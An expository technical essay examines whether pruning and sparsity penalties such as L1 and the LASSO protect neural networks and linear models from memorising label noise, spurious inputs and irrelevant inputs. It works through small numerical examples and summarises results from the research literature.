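# Pruning and sparsity penalties as protection against overfitting to noise

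## What it means for a network to memorise noise, and why sparsity might prevent it

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match examples with known answers, called labels. Overfitting happens when the network also matches accidents of those examples, such as wrong labels or meaningless inputs, and its predictions on new data get worse as a result. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and a sparsity penalty adds a term to the training objective that pushes weights to zero. Engineers mostly prune networks to make them smaller and faster. Many have also believed that a network with fewer weights is less able to fit accidents. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this view as widely held and traces it to pruning papers of the early 1990s.

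### Fitting random labels exactly

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit every training example exactly. A very small case is enough to see what follows. Take a linear model with three inputs, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and two training examples, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Toss a coin for each label, and suppose the labels come out as +1 and −1. An exact fit requires

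w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ − w₃ = −1.

Two equations do not determine three unknowns. For any value t of w₃, the weights (1 − t, t − 1, t) fit both labels exactly. The model could have fitted any other coin tosses too, because the weights (y₁, y₂, 0) fit any pair of labels y₁ and y₂. The training error is therefore zero even though the labels are random. An exact fit to the training data, including its noise, is called interpolation. The training error is the same for every t, but predictions on new data can depend on t. For the new input (1, 0, 0), the model predicts 1 if t is 0, and 0 if t is 1.

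*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule. Fitting n examples with d inputs exactly means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d exceeds n and the examples are linearly independent, infinitely many solutions exist whatever the labels. The paper also shows which solution stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches in a linear model. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, that solution is t = 2/3.

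Deep networks can also memorise noise in large datasets. Zhang and colleagues put random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained a version of the Inception image network on it. The network had about 1.65 million weights, or some 33 per photograph. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on test images, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels without weight decay or image cropping, the same network scored 85.75 per cent on test images. It could also fit the training labels when the pictures were replaced with random pixels.

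Label noise is the milder and more realistic version of this, in which some training labels are wrong, either by accident or because an experimenter changed them. Experimenters usually add the noise themselves so that they know which labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised.

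Fitting an example is not yet memorising it. A photograph of a truck with the label "truck" may come out right because the network has learned what trucks have in common. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use "memorisation" as just another word for fitting or learning. They favour a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which compares training with and without the example:

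mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here f is a model trained on the whole set, f₋ᵢ is a model trained on everything except example i, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. An ordinary photograph of a truck, correctly labelled, scores near 0. A truck labelled "frog" scores near 1, because a model will hardly ever output "frog" for it unless it was trained on that label. In the random-label experiment, a model would predict a left-out photograph's label correctly about one time in ten, so the typical score is near 0.9. A rare but correctly labelled example can also score high, so memorising an example does not always mean fitting noise.

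Memorised noise does not always do harm. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) set up a task with one informative input, which takes eight values, and 16 coin-flip inputs unrelated to the label. Each label had a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being wrong, depending on the informative input. Five learning methods all fitted 4,096 such examples almost perfectly, but their excess error (error beyond that of the best possible classifier) ranged from 0.001 to 0.131. A full-depth decision tree had the highest excess error, and a purpose-built method had the lowest. That method stores the training examples in a look-up table, wrong labels included, and uses the table only when an input matches an entry exactly. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative value, so a single wrong label has little effect on the vote.

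Nikolaou proves that every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, n·H(Y|X) bits, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label once the input is known. In this task that is about 2,400 bits. The methods differ in how much the stored noise affects their predictions on new inputs. A pruned network that still fits every training label stores as much noise as before, so pruning can help only by changing how much that noise affects predictions on new inputs.

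A model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, so test error need not keep rising as models grow. In double descent, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it, test error first falls as capacity increases, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit all the training data, and then falls again. At the threshold there is essentially one exact solution, and it is very sensitive to noise. Larger models have many exact solutions, and training can find one that is less sensitive. More label noise makes the peak higher, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve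 with size. He et al. found a related curve when they removed weights from a network of fixed size.

### Irrelevant, spurious and redundant features

Noise can come from the inputs as well as from wrong labels. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, whether an original input or a quantity the network computes internally.

An irrelevant feature has no statistical relation to the label. The 16 coin flips in Nikolaou's task (some papers call such inputs "random features") are irrelevant by construction, so weights on them can only fit chance patterns in the training data. Irrelevance is harder to establish in real data, because a feature can look useless on its own and still matter. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give an example with two inputs, each near 0 or 1, where the class is determined by whether the two differ,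 and neither input carries any information about the class on its own.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). If the cows in a set of photographs mostly stand on grass, a classifier can score well using the green background alone, but it will then fail on a cow standing on sand. It will still do well on new photographs from the same pastures, so an ordinary test set cannot expose the problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) objects that some authors apply "spurious" to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. The narrower sense, in which the feature fails under changed conditions, is the one that matters for pruning.

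A feature is redundant when other features already carry its useful information, as when a dataset records the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy* (Yu and Liu, 2004) showed that testing features for relevance alone is not enough to select them efficiently, and proposed analysing redundancy separately.

Removing features that seem redundant can make a classifier more vulnerable to noise. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two classes with centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), where each input has independent normal scatter with a standard deviation of 1. The second input looks redundant because it separates the classes exactly as well as the first. But averaging the two keeps the centres 2 apart and shrinks the scatter by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel. With a cut-off at zero, one input alone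 misclassifies about 16 per cent of cases and the average about 8 per cent, so discarding the second input as a duplicate would roughly double the error rate.

One of two inputs adds nothing only when it is an exact copy of the other, including its errors. Removing the copy then loses no information, but it also removes no noise, because the remaining input has the same errors. So if a heavily pruned network performs as well as the dense model (the same network with no weights removed), pruning may have removed only duplicates, and equal accuracy is not evidence that it removed noise.

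### Penalties, pruning and budgets

Training with a penalty minimises the error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. An L0 penalty counts the non-zero weights, an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. The three penalties rank exact fits to the coin-toss labels differently, as three of those fits show.

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
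|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L0 and L1 penalties are both smaller for the solution with a single weight. The L2 penalty is smaller for the one that uses all three inputs, because squaring penalises one large weight more than several small ones. An L2 penalty, known in deep learning as weight decay, therefore shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. An L1 penalty does produce exact zeros, which is why the LASSO adds one to least-squares regression. If two identical inputs must share a total weight of 1, the L2 penalty is smallest when each gets half, the L0 penalty is smallest when one gets everything, and the L1 penalty is the same for any split.

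L0, the number of nonzero weights, is the most direct measure of sparsity. It is also the hardest to optimise, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training. In 2003, Guyon and Elisseeff knew of no algorithm that directly minimised the number of variables for non-linear predictors.

Pruning usually starts from a trained network. The most common rule, pruning by weight size, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that a weight near zero contributes little. In the notation of He and colleagues, each of the d weights has a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is removed. Sparsity is then 1 − Σmᵢ/d, the fraction of weights at zero, and density is the fraction that remain.

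Pruning often lowers accuracy, so retraining follows. Retraining can continue from the surviving weights' current values (fine-tuning), return them to near their initial values (rewinding), or start again from new random values. He and colleagues alternated pruning and retraining, removing 20 per cent of the weights each time. If each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining weights, about 11 per cent are left after ten rounds. Retraining uses the same labels as before, including the wrong ones, so the network can relearn any noise that pruning made it forget.

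A limit on the number of weights can apply to each layer separately or to the whole network at once. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks with Global Sparsity Constraint*, write the global version as Σmᵢ ≤ K, where mᵢ is 1 if weight i is kept and 0 otherwise, and K is the number of weights to keep. A global limit lets some layers keep more weights than others, which equal quotas do not. But if weights are chosen by size, a global limit can remove an entire layer. Suppose one layer has 100 weights of size about 1 and the next has 100 weights of size about 0.01. Keeping the largest half across the network removes every weight in the second layer, so no signal gets through. Zhou and colleagues address this by giving each weight a probability of being kept, learning the probabilities along with the weights, and capping the sum of the probabilities at K.

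### The argument for sparsity

The case for sparsity as protection against noise rests on three premises:

1. Fitting noise uses weights that the real pattern does not need.
2. A limit on the number of weights removes those weights first.
3. The weights that remain can still learn the pattern.

In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), Zhou, Lin and colleagues hold a network to a global sparsity constraint throughout training. They reason that the part of the network in use is too small to include all the spurious and irrelevant features, which always far outnumber the useful ones, so it can reach a low error only by using the useful ones.

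The counting argument is persuasive for irrelevant features, since fitting thousands of accidental labels should take a great many of them. It is much weaker for spurious features, because something like a green background is a single feature that even a very sparse network can represent.

Whether noise occupies weights of its own has to be tested by experiment. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 (clock arithmetic with 113 hours) after replacing up to 80 per cent of the training answers with wrong ones. Networks that have learned this kind of addition have weights that rise and fall in waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden neuron. Accuracy on unseen sums became nearly perfect even at 80 per cent noise, which shows that the network had learned the rule but the noise had masked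 it. The discarded frequencies retained most of the fit to the wrong answers.

That seems to support the first premise, but the separation was not between whole neurons or individual weights, which are what pruning removes. When Liu and Lu sorted whole neurons into a generalising part and a memorising part, accuracy improved by less, because the rule was spread over neurons that also stored noise. Each individual weight is likewise the sum of a rule part and a noise part, so setting it to zero removes both.

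The coin-toss model shows how a limit on weights can fail to remove the noise first. Gradient descent ends at the weights (1/3, −1/3, 2/3). Pruning by weight size deletes the first two and leaves 2/3 on the third input. Retraining raises that weight to 1, and the model again fits both random labels exactly, so removing two-thirds of the weights has removed none of the noise. The limit does have some effect, since a model with one weight can fit only two of the four possible outcomes of the coin tosses, those where the labels differ, while a model with two weights can fit all four. But it still fits those two outcomes by putting one large weight on an irrelevant input that happened to line up with the labels.

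Large networks have a lot of this slack. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights. The Inception network would still have 165,000 at 90 per cent sparsity. The construction is artificial, and ordinary training may never produce anything like it. Still, a limit on the number of weights alone gives little guarantee against memorisation until sparsity is very high.

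Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish capacity from parameter count in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The capacity of a class of models is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Classical learning theory proves that training error is a good guide to true error when capacity is low, which is the well-founded part of the case for sparsity. But a class with few parameters can still have high capacity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, yet their capacity is infinite because, with the right α, they can reproduce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

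A sparse network may have too few weights left to learn the pattern. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to hard restrictions in general because they rule out solutions that may be needed to fit the data, and favours a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson's example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher terms only when the fit requires them. In repeated fits to three test problems, it did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size. By this standard, an L1 penalty is soft because any weight can still become non-zero if that reduces the error enough. A limit of K non-zero weights is hard, and so is pruning followed by retraining, since the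 deleted weights stay at zero even if they are needed to learn the pattern.

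## LASSO regression with many irrelevant inputs

In linear regression each input has one weight, or coefficient, and the true coefficient of an irrelevant input is zero. A method that set just those coefficients to zero would remove noise without losing any of the pattern, so the case for sparsity should be strongest here. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") as a practical way to do this. The older method, searching for the best subset of inputs, was impractical beyond about 30 inputs, and small changes in the data could change the chosen subset completely.

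### The penalty and soft-thresholding

In its original, constrained form, the LASSO chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼwⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ|wⱼ| ≤ t.

The penalised form drops the limit t and minimises

Σᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼwⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λΣⱼ|wⱼ|.

For each limit t, there is a λ that gives the same solution, and a tighter limit means a larger λ. Tibshirani explains the exact zeros with a picture for two coefficients. The limit |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the points of equal squared error form ellipses around the unpenalised solution. The LASSO solution is where a growing ellipse first touches the diamond, often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. An L2 limit is a circle, which has no corners, so it rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero.

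When the inputs are uncorrelated, the solution has a simple formula. Scale each input so that its squares sum to 1. The squared error then splits into a constant plus a separate term (wⱼ − zⱼ)² for each coefficient, where zⱼ is the value that ordinary least squares would give. Each coefficient therefore minimises its own expression,

(w − z)² + λ|w|.

Suppose z is positive. For w above zero, the slope of this expression is 2(w − z) + λ, which vanishes at w = z − λ/2. If z is less than λ/2, that point lies below zero, the expression rises all the way from zero upwards, and the minimum is at exactly zero. Negative z gives the mirror image, so

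ŵ = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ/2, 0).

This rule is called soft-thresholding. Any value within λ/2 of zero becomes zero, and every other value moves λ/2 closer to zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, compare it with the L2 solution, z/(1 + λ), which shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. An L0 penalty gives hard-thresholding, which leaves z unchanged if its absolute value exceeds √λ and otherwise sets it to zero. With uncorrelated inputs, hard-thresholding is the same as pruning the least-squares fit by weight size. Retraining afterwards changes nothing, because the remaining coefficients already have their least-squares values.

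### An example with 1,000 coefficients

This example has 1,000 coefficients, of which five equal 6 and the other 995 are zero. Each is observed once, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The score is the expected sum of squared differences between the estimates and the true coefficients. For uncorrelated inputs on the scale above, this is also the expected total squared error of the predictions at the training inputs, measured against the noise-free values.

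With no penalty, each estimate is simply the observation, noise included, and the total error is 1,000.

L2 shrinkage multiplies every observation by some factor c. The squares of the five real coefficients sum to 5 × 36 = 180, so the expected error is 1000c² + 180(1 − c)². Its minimum is 152.5, at c = 180/1180 ≈ 0.153. This much shrinkage removes most of the noise but also most of the signal, since an observation of 6 becomes about 0.9. The five real coefficients account for 129 of the 152.5.

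A standard threshold for soft-thresholding is √(2 ln 1000), or about 3.72, which the largest of 1,000 noise values seldom exceeds. On average, the estimates of only 0.2 of the 995 zero coefficients exceed it, and together they add about 0.02 to the error. Each real coefficient comes out too small by about 3.72, which adds slightly less than 3.72² + 1 = 14.8 to the error. The total error is about 73.8, less than half the L2 error.

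If the same sum of squares, 180, is spread evenly over all 1,000 coefficients, each is about 0.42. The L2 error is still 152.5, because the formula depends only on the sum of squares. Soft-thresholding sets almost every coefficient to zero and loses the whole signal, so its error is 180. No choice of threshold brings that error below 179.

| Method | Five coefficients of 6 | 1,000 coefficients of 0.42 |
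|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best L2 shrinkage | 152.5 | 152.5 |
| Soft-thresholding at 3.72 | 73.8 | 180 |
| Hard-thresholding at 3.72 | 9.8 | 187 |

A benchmark that Tibshirani takes from the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone shows that the poor result in the second column is not specific to the LASSO. The benchmark is a selector that is given the true coefficients and keeps an observation only when the true value exceeds the noise level. Its error is 5 in the sparse case, one unit for each coefficient it keeps. In the spread-out case every coefficient is below the noise level, so it keeps none and its error is 180. A method that only keeps or deletes coefficients therefore does worse than L2 shrinkage in the spread-out case, even when it makes the best possible choice of which ones to keep.

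Tibshirani's simulations gave the same pattern with correlated inputs. Each used 20 observations of eight inputs. When three inputs mattered (with coefficients 3, 1.5 and 2), the median squared error was 1.93 for the LASSO and 3.21 for ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. When all eight had a coefficient of 0.85, the error was 4.87 for the LASSO and 2.30 for ridge regression. An L1 penalty protects against noise when only a few inputs matter, but it can do harm when many inputs each have a small effect.

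### Ng's theorem on irrelevant inputs

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, asked how many training examples logistic regression needs as irrelevant inputs are added. Logistic regression predicts the probability that a yes-or-no label is "yes" as 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)).

The first half of the answer concerns the L1 penalty. Suppose that some model using only r of the d inputs, with no coefficient larger than K, predicts well. Ng fits L1-penalised models of several strengths and picks the one that does best on held-out data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is within ε of the good model's, provided the number of examples is at least of the order of

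log d × (a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε and log(1/δ)).

Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles log d.

The logarithm comes from counting models. If a model's absolute coefficients sum to at most B and its inputs lie between −1 and 1, it is close to an average of about B²/ε² simple models. Each simple model uses either a single input, with a plus or minus sign, or no input, so there are 2d + 1 choices. About (2d + 1)^(B²/ε²) averages are therefore enough to approximate every model the penalty allows. The data needed to tell good models from bad ones grow with the logarithm of that count, and hence with log d.

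The second half is a lower bound for rotation-invariant learners. A learner is rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when the same rotation is applied to all the training inputs and the test input. L2-penalised logistic regression has this property because rotating w along with the inputs changes neither the products w·x nor the length of w. L1-penalised regression lacks it because rotation can change the penalty. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) have an L1 penalty of 1, but turning them through 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. The true coefficients in the table's two columns have the same length, so one set is a rotation of the other. This is why L2 shrinkage has the same error in both columns, while the error of soft-thresholding rises from 73.8 to 180.

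Ng proves that for every rotation-invariant learner there is a problem with d inputs and no label noise, where the label is 1 if one particular input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, but the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. A good feature-selection method needs only about log d examples.

The proof has three steps:

1. Linear classifiers with d inputs can label d + 1 suitably placed points in every possible way. A classical result then says that, for any learner, some linear classification problem requires of the order of d/ε examples.
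2. The labels in that hard problem depend on w·x for some direction w. Rotate the inputs until w lies along the first axis, and the labels depend on the first input alone.
3. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions on the rotated problem as on the original, so it needs just as many examples for the one that looks easy.

This is a worst-case result, and the hard problem may have an odd distribution of inputs. Ng's experiments suggest that the same effect occurs with ordinary data. Ng used 100 examples with normally distributed inputs, only one of which was relevant, and set aside 30 of them for choosing the penalty. As the number of inputs rose to 1,000, the L1 version's error stayed low, while the L2 version's error rapidly approached 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. L1 also did clearly better with three relevant inputs, and when each input was half as relevant as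 the one before.

Ng argues that irrelevant inputs also hurt support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. These are rotation invariant too, although they are known to work well with very many inputs. Their accuracy depends on the width of the gap relative to the spread of the data, and irrelevant inputs increase the spread without changing the gap.

### Which neural networks the theorem covers

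Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes multi-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, as long as the starting weights are drawn from a distribution that favours no direction, such as independent normals. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In a fully connected first layer, each neuron uses the input x only through the product w·x, and each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x to w. If all the inputs rotate, the weights rotate with them and the products stay the same, so the later layers, whatever their form, receive the same numbers. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) extends the result to first layers that start at zero.

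The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because each unit in their first layer receives only a small patch of the image. It also does not cover networks with an L1 penalty or a pruning mask on the first layer, since both treat the individual inputs as special. Methods outside the theorem can still handle irrelevant inputs badly. The popular training methods Adam and AdaGrad also break the invariance, by giving each weight its own step size, but in Warmuth and colleagues' analysis of linear regression they moved away from sparse solutions and learned the noise before the signal.

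Warmuth and colleagues also tested a network with two hidden layers on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its test accuracy was 85 per cent on the ordinary pictures, but fell to 71 per cent when they doubled the number of inputs by adding pixels of pure noise. The first-layer weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the real ones. They then replaced each first-layer weight w with a product uv and trained u and v. This version scored 85 per cent both with and without the noise pixels. In a product, the speed at which a weight changes depends on its current size, so weights that start small stay small if their gradients have no consistent direction. Training u and v therefore favours sparse solutions without any penalty, though in linear regression it works only if training stops before the model fits the noise.

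One might expect the problem to disappear once there are more examples than inputs. Without label noise it does, at least in linear regression, where d independent examples are enough for least squares to find the one relevant input exactly. Label noise brings the gap back. Warmuth and colleagues consider a target that equals one input plus noise of variance σ², with m training examples per input. Any rotation-invariant learner then has an expected error of at least

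((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m),

on a scale where predicting zero every time has an error of 1. With σ² = 1 and ten examples per input, that is about 0.09 however large d is. The error of the product version is of the order of σ² log d/(md), which shrinks as d grows.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classification. The labels are drawn at random from the true probabilities, and s of the d inputs are relevant. A learner that saw the probabilities could recover the coefficients exactly once n exceeded d, so the randomness of the labels is the only source of difficulty. Rotation-invariant learners have an excess loss of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, even with optimal early stopping. For the product version, the paper gives a rate of s log d/n. Its proven bound also contains a small term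 that does not shrink as n grows, so the proof falls slightly short of that rate, although the simulations are consistent with it.

### Choosing the right inputs and predicting well

A LASSO model can predict well and still include many irrelevant inputs. In the 1,000-coefficient example, a threshold of 3.72 picks out the five real coefficients almost perfectly but shrinks each of them by 3.72, which causes nearly all of the error. Hard-thresholding at the same level does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, and its error is 9.8 instead of 73.8. The LASSO can reduce the shrinkage only by lowering the threshold, which admits more irrelevant inputs. Its error is lowest, at roughly 35, when the threshold is about 2.15, and the model then contains about 31 irrelevant inputs and the five relevant ones. The irrelevant inputs add only about 7 to the error because most of them barely pass the threshold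 and so get small coefficients.

*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) cites a proof by Leng and colleagues that, with uncorrelated inputs, the penalty that gives the most accurate coefficients does not reliably select the right inputs, however large the sample. Tibshirani's simulation with three relevant inputs illustrates this on a small scale. The LASSO chose exactly those three in only 2.5 per cent of runs, but it included all three in 95.5 per cent. Subset selection found the exact set more often, in 24 per cent of runs, but missed at least one relevant input in almost half of all runs. For prediction, leaving out a relevant input usually does more harm than including an irrelevant one.

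#### Irrelevant inputs that enter early

Shrinkage can also cause false selections directly. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 examples with 1,000 independent inputs, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4, and noise of variance 1. They started with a penalty so large that every coefficient was zero, then gradually lowered it to let inputs enter the model. On average, the first irrelevant input entered after about 32 of the 200 relevant ones. By the time all 200 had entered, about 15 per cent of the selected inputs were irrelevant. Ranking the inputs by the size of their least-squares coefficients would have put the 200 relevant ones first almost every time, so in this case pruning by weight size selects better than the LASSO.

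The cause is what Su and colleagues call shrinkage noise. While the penalty is high, the relevant inputs already in the model have coefficients that are too small, so much of their effect remains in the residuals (the part of the labels that the model has not yet explained). This leftover effect acts like noise, and some irrelevant inputs happen to correlate with it strongly enough to enter the model, so the problem occurs even when the labels contain no noise. It fades when very few inputs are relevant, because the leftover effect is then small. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the problem became marked only above about 70 relevant inputs. An L0 penalty is hard to optimise but avoids the problem when the real coefficients are large enough. Su and colleagues counted selected inputs and did not measure prediction error, so their result is a warning about treating the inputs selected by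 the LASSO as a list of the relevant ones.

#### Correlated inputs

Correlation can make the LASSO select a wrong input at every useful strength of penalty. In an example from Zhao and Yu, the label is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent. A third input has no effect of its own but is built from the other two:

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e,

where e is independent noise of variance 1. The LASSO picks x₃ first and never drops it, even with 1,000 examples.

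LASSO keeps x₃ because giving it a coefficient c allows the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to fall by 2c/3 each, which lowers the L1 penalty by λ(4c/3 − c) = λc/3. The noise in x₃ adds c²/9 to the squared error per example. For small c, the drop in the penalty is larger than the added error, and with λ measured per example the best value is c = 3λ/2. Only a penalty of zero would remove x₃ from the model. At the best value of c, however, the added error is only c²/9 = λ²/4, which vanishes as more data allow a smaller penalty.

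If the coefficients are −2 and 3 instead, using x₃ no longer reduces the penalty, and the LASSO can select correctly. Zhao and Yu's general condition is that the relevant inputs must not represent any irrelevant input too well, given the signs of the relevant inputs' coefficients. The condition often fails. In random correlation matrices for 32 inputs, it held 83 per cent of the time with four relevant inputs and 1.3 per cent of the time with 16. With 256 inputs, 64 of them relevant, it never held in 1,000 trials.

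Even when the condition fails, the LASSO can still estimate the coefficients well. Meinshausen and Yu (2009) prove in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* that under weaker limits on correlation, the estimates approach the true coefficients as the sample grows. The LASSO then selects the important inputs with high probability and gives very small coefficients to those it selects wrongly.

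The LASSO's choice among near-duplicate inputs can hurt prediction. Zou and Hastie observe that when several inputs are highly correlated, the LASSO tends to keep an arbitrary one of them, so a slightly different sample can change the choice. Unless the inputs are exact copies, keeping only one loses the benefit of averaging them, as in Guyon and Elisseeff's example with two inputs.

Zou and Hastie tested the LASSO on correlated inputs in simulations. One had 40 moderately correlated inputs, of which 20 mattered. The median squared error was 65.0 for the LASSO and 39.5 for ridge regression. Another had three groups of five nearly identical relevant inputs, plus 25 irrelevant ones. There the LASSO did better, with an error of 46.6 against 64.5, because ridge regression keeps all the irrelevant inputs. The elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties so that similar inputs share their weight,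 did better than both, with an error of 34.5. It typically kept 16 inputs, close to the true 15, while the LASSO kept 11.

The LASSO also cannot select more inputs than there are training examples. Zou and Hastie had data on 7,129 genes but only 38 leukaemia patients to train on, so a LASSO model could have used at most 38 genes. Their elastic net used 45 and classified all 34 test patients correctly. This limit can therefore exclude useful inputs for reasons unrelated to noise.

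## Fitting noisy data exactly with the smallest L1 norm

A LASSO penalty does two things at once. It favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, and it lets the model miss the training labels slightly instead of fitting all their noise. To see whether the preference for sparse solutions gives any protection by itself, one can keep the preference but demand an exact fit. Of the many sets of weights that fit exactly, the minimum-L1-norm interpolator is the one that solves

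minimise Σⱼ|wⱼ| subject to w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every training example i.

Statisticians also call this method basis pursuit. *Minimum ℓ₁-norm interpolators* (2021) explains that it is the limit of the LASSO as the penalty goes to zero (ℓ₁ is another way of writing L1). In that limit, the penalty still selects among exact fits but no longer causes any training error. For the two coin-toss labels in the three-input example, the solution is (0, 0, 1), which puts the only non-zero weight on an irrelevant input. With normally distributed inputs, the solution has at most n non-zero weights for n examples, as with the LASSO.

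### How slowly the error falls

When the labels contain no noise and few inputs matter, this method recovers the true coefficients exactly. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ₁-norm interpolation of noisy data*, worked out what happens when there is noise. They assume d independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, a true rule that uses only a few of them, and label noise of variance σ². The error is the expected squared difference between a prediction for a new input and its noise-free label. It is close to

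σ² / ln(d/n).

The error does go to zero as d/n grows, but extremely slowly.

| Inputs per example (d/n) | Error as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

Halving the error means squaring the ratio. An error of 1 per cent of the noise variance would take about 10⁴³ inputs per example.

The theorem holds for large n when d is at least of order n(ln n)² but less than exponential in a small power of n, and the number of relevant inputs is at most of order n/(ln(d/n))⁵. The formula omits a correction that shrinks only like 1/√ln(d/n) relative to the main term, so the figure for a ratio of 10 is at best a rough guide. But in simulations with 400 examples, the measured error followed the formula closely.

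Before this result, the best upper bounds were of order σ² however many inputs there were, and other researchers had conjectured that the error would never vanish. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, have since proved the same rate in a different way, using the geometry of random polytopes.

With a well-chosen positive penalty, the LASSO's error is of the order of sσ²(ln d)/n, where s is the number of relevant inputs. For one relevant input, 400 examples and 20,000 inputs, that is about 0.025σ², ignoring constant factors. The interpolator's error is about 0.26σ², roughly ten times as much. With the number of inputs fixed at 20,000, going from 200 examples to 400 raises the interpolator's error from 0.22σ² to 0.26σ², because each extra example adds noise that the model must fit. Most of the LASSO's protection against noise therefore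 comes from leaving some of the noise unfitted.

### Why a sparse fit is sensitive to noise

A case with one training example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the label is pure noise of size 1 and the d inputs are independent normal values with variance 1. The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm puts all the weight on the input with the largest absolute value, since that input needs the least weight to produce a 1. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.4, so the weight is about 0.29 in size and the expected squared error on a new example is about 0.09.

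The solution with the smallest L2 norm gives each input a weight proportional to its value. The expected error is 1/Σxⱼ², or about 0.001, because the 1,000 small contributions mostly cancel on a new example.

With a million inputs, the L2 error falls to about 0.000001, but the L1 error falls only to about 0.04. The largest of d normal values grows only like √(2 ln d), so extra inputs hardly reduce the weight in the L1 solution.

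Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, prove a version of this for any method that fits n noisy labels exactly with at most s non-zero weights. For normally distributed inputs, and noise that is not too small compared with the signal, the excess error is at least a constant times

σ²n / (s · ln²(3d/s)), for s of at least n.

The bound does not depend on how the method chose its s weights, so it also applies to a linear model that someone has pruned and retrained until it fits every label again. The fewer weights such a model has, the higher this minimum error. The "foolish crowd" of the title is the many weights that each hold a fragment of the noise. The phrase plays on the wisdom of crowds, where many independent errors average out.

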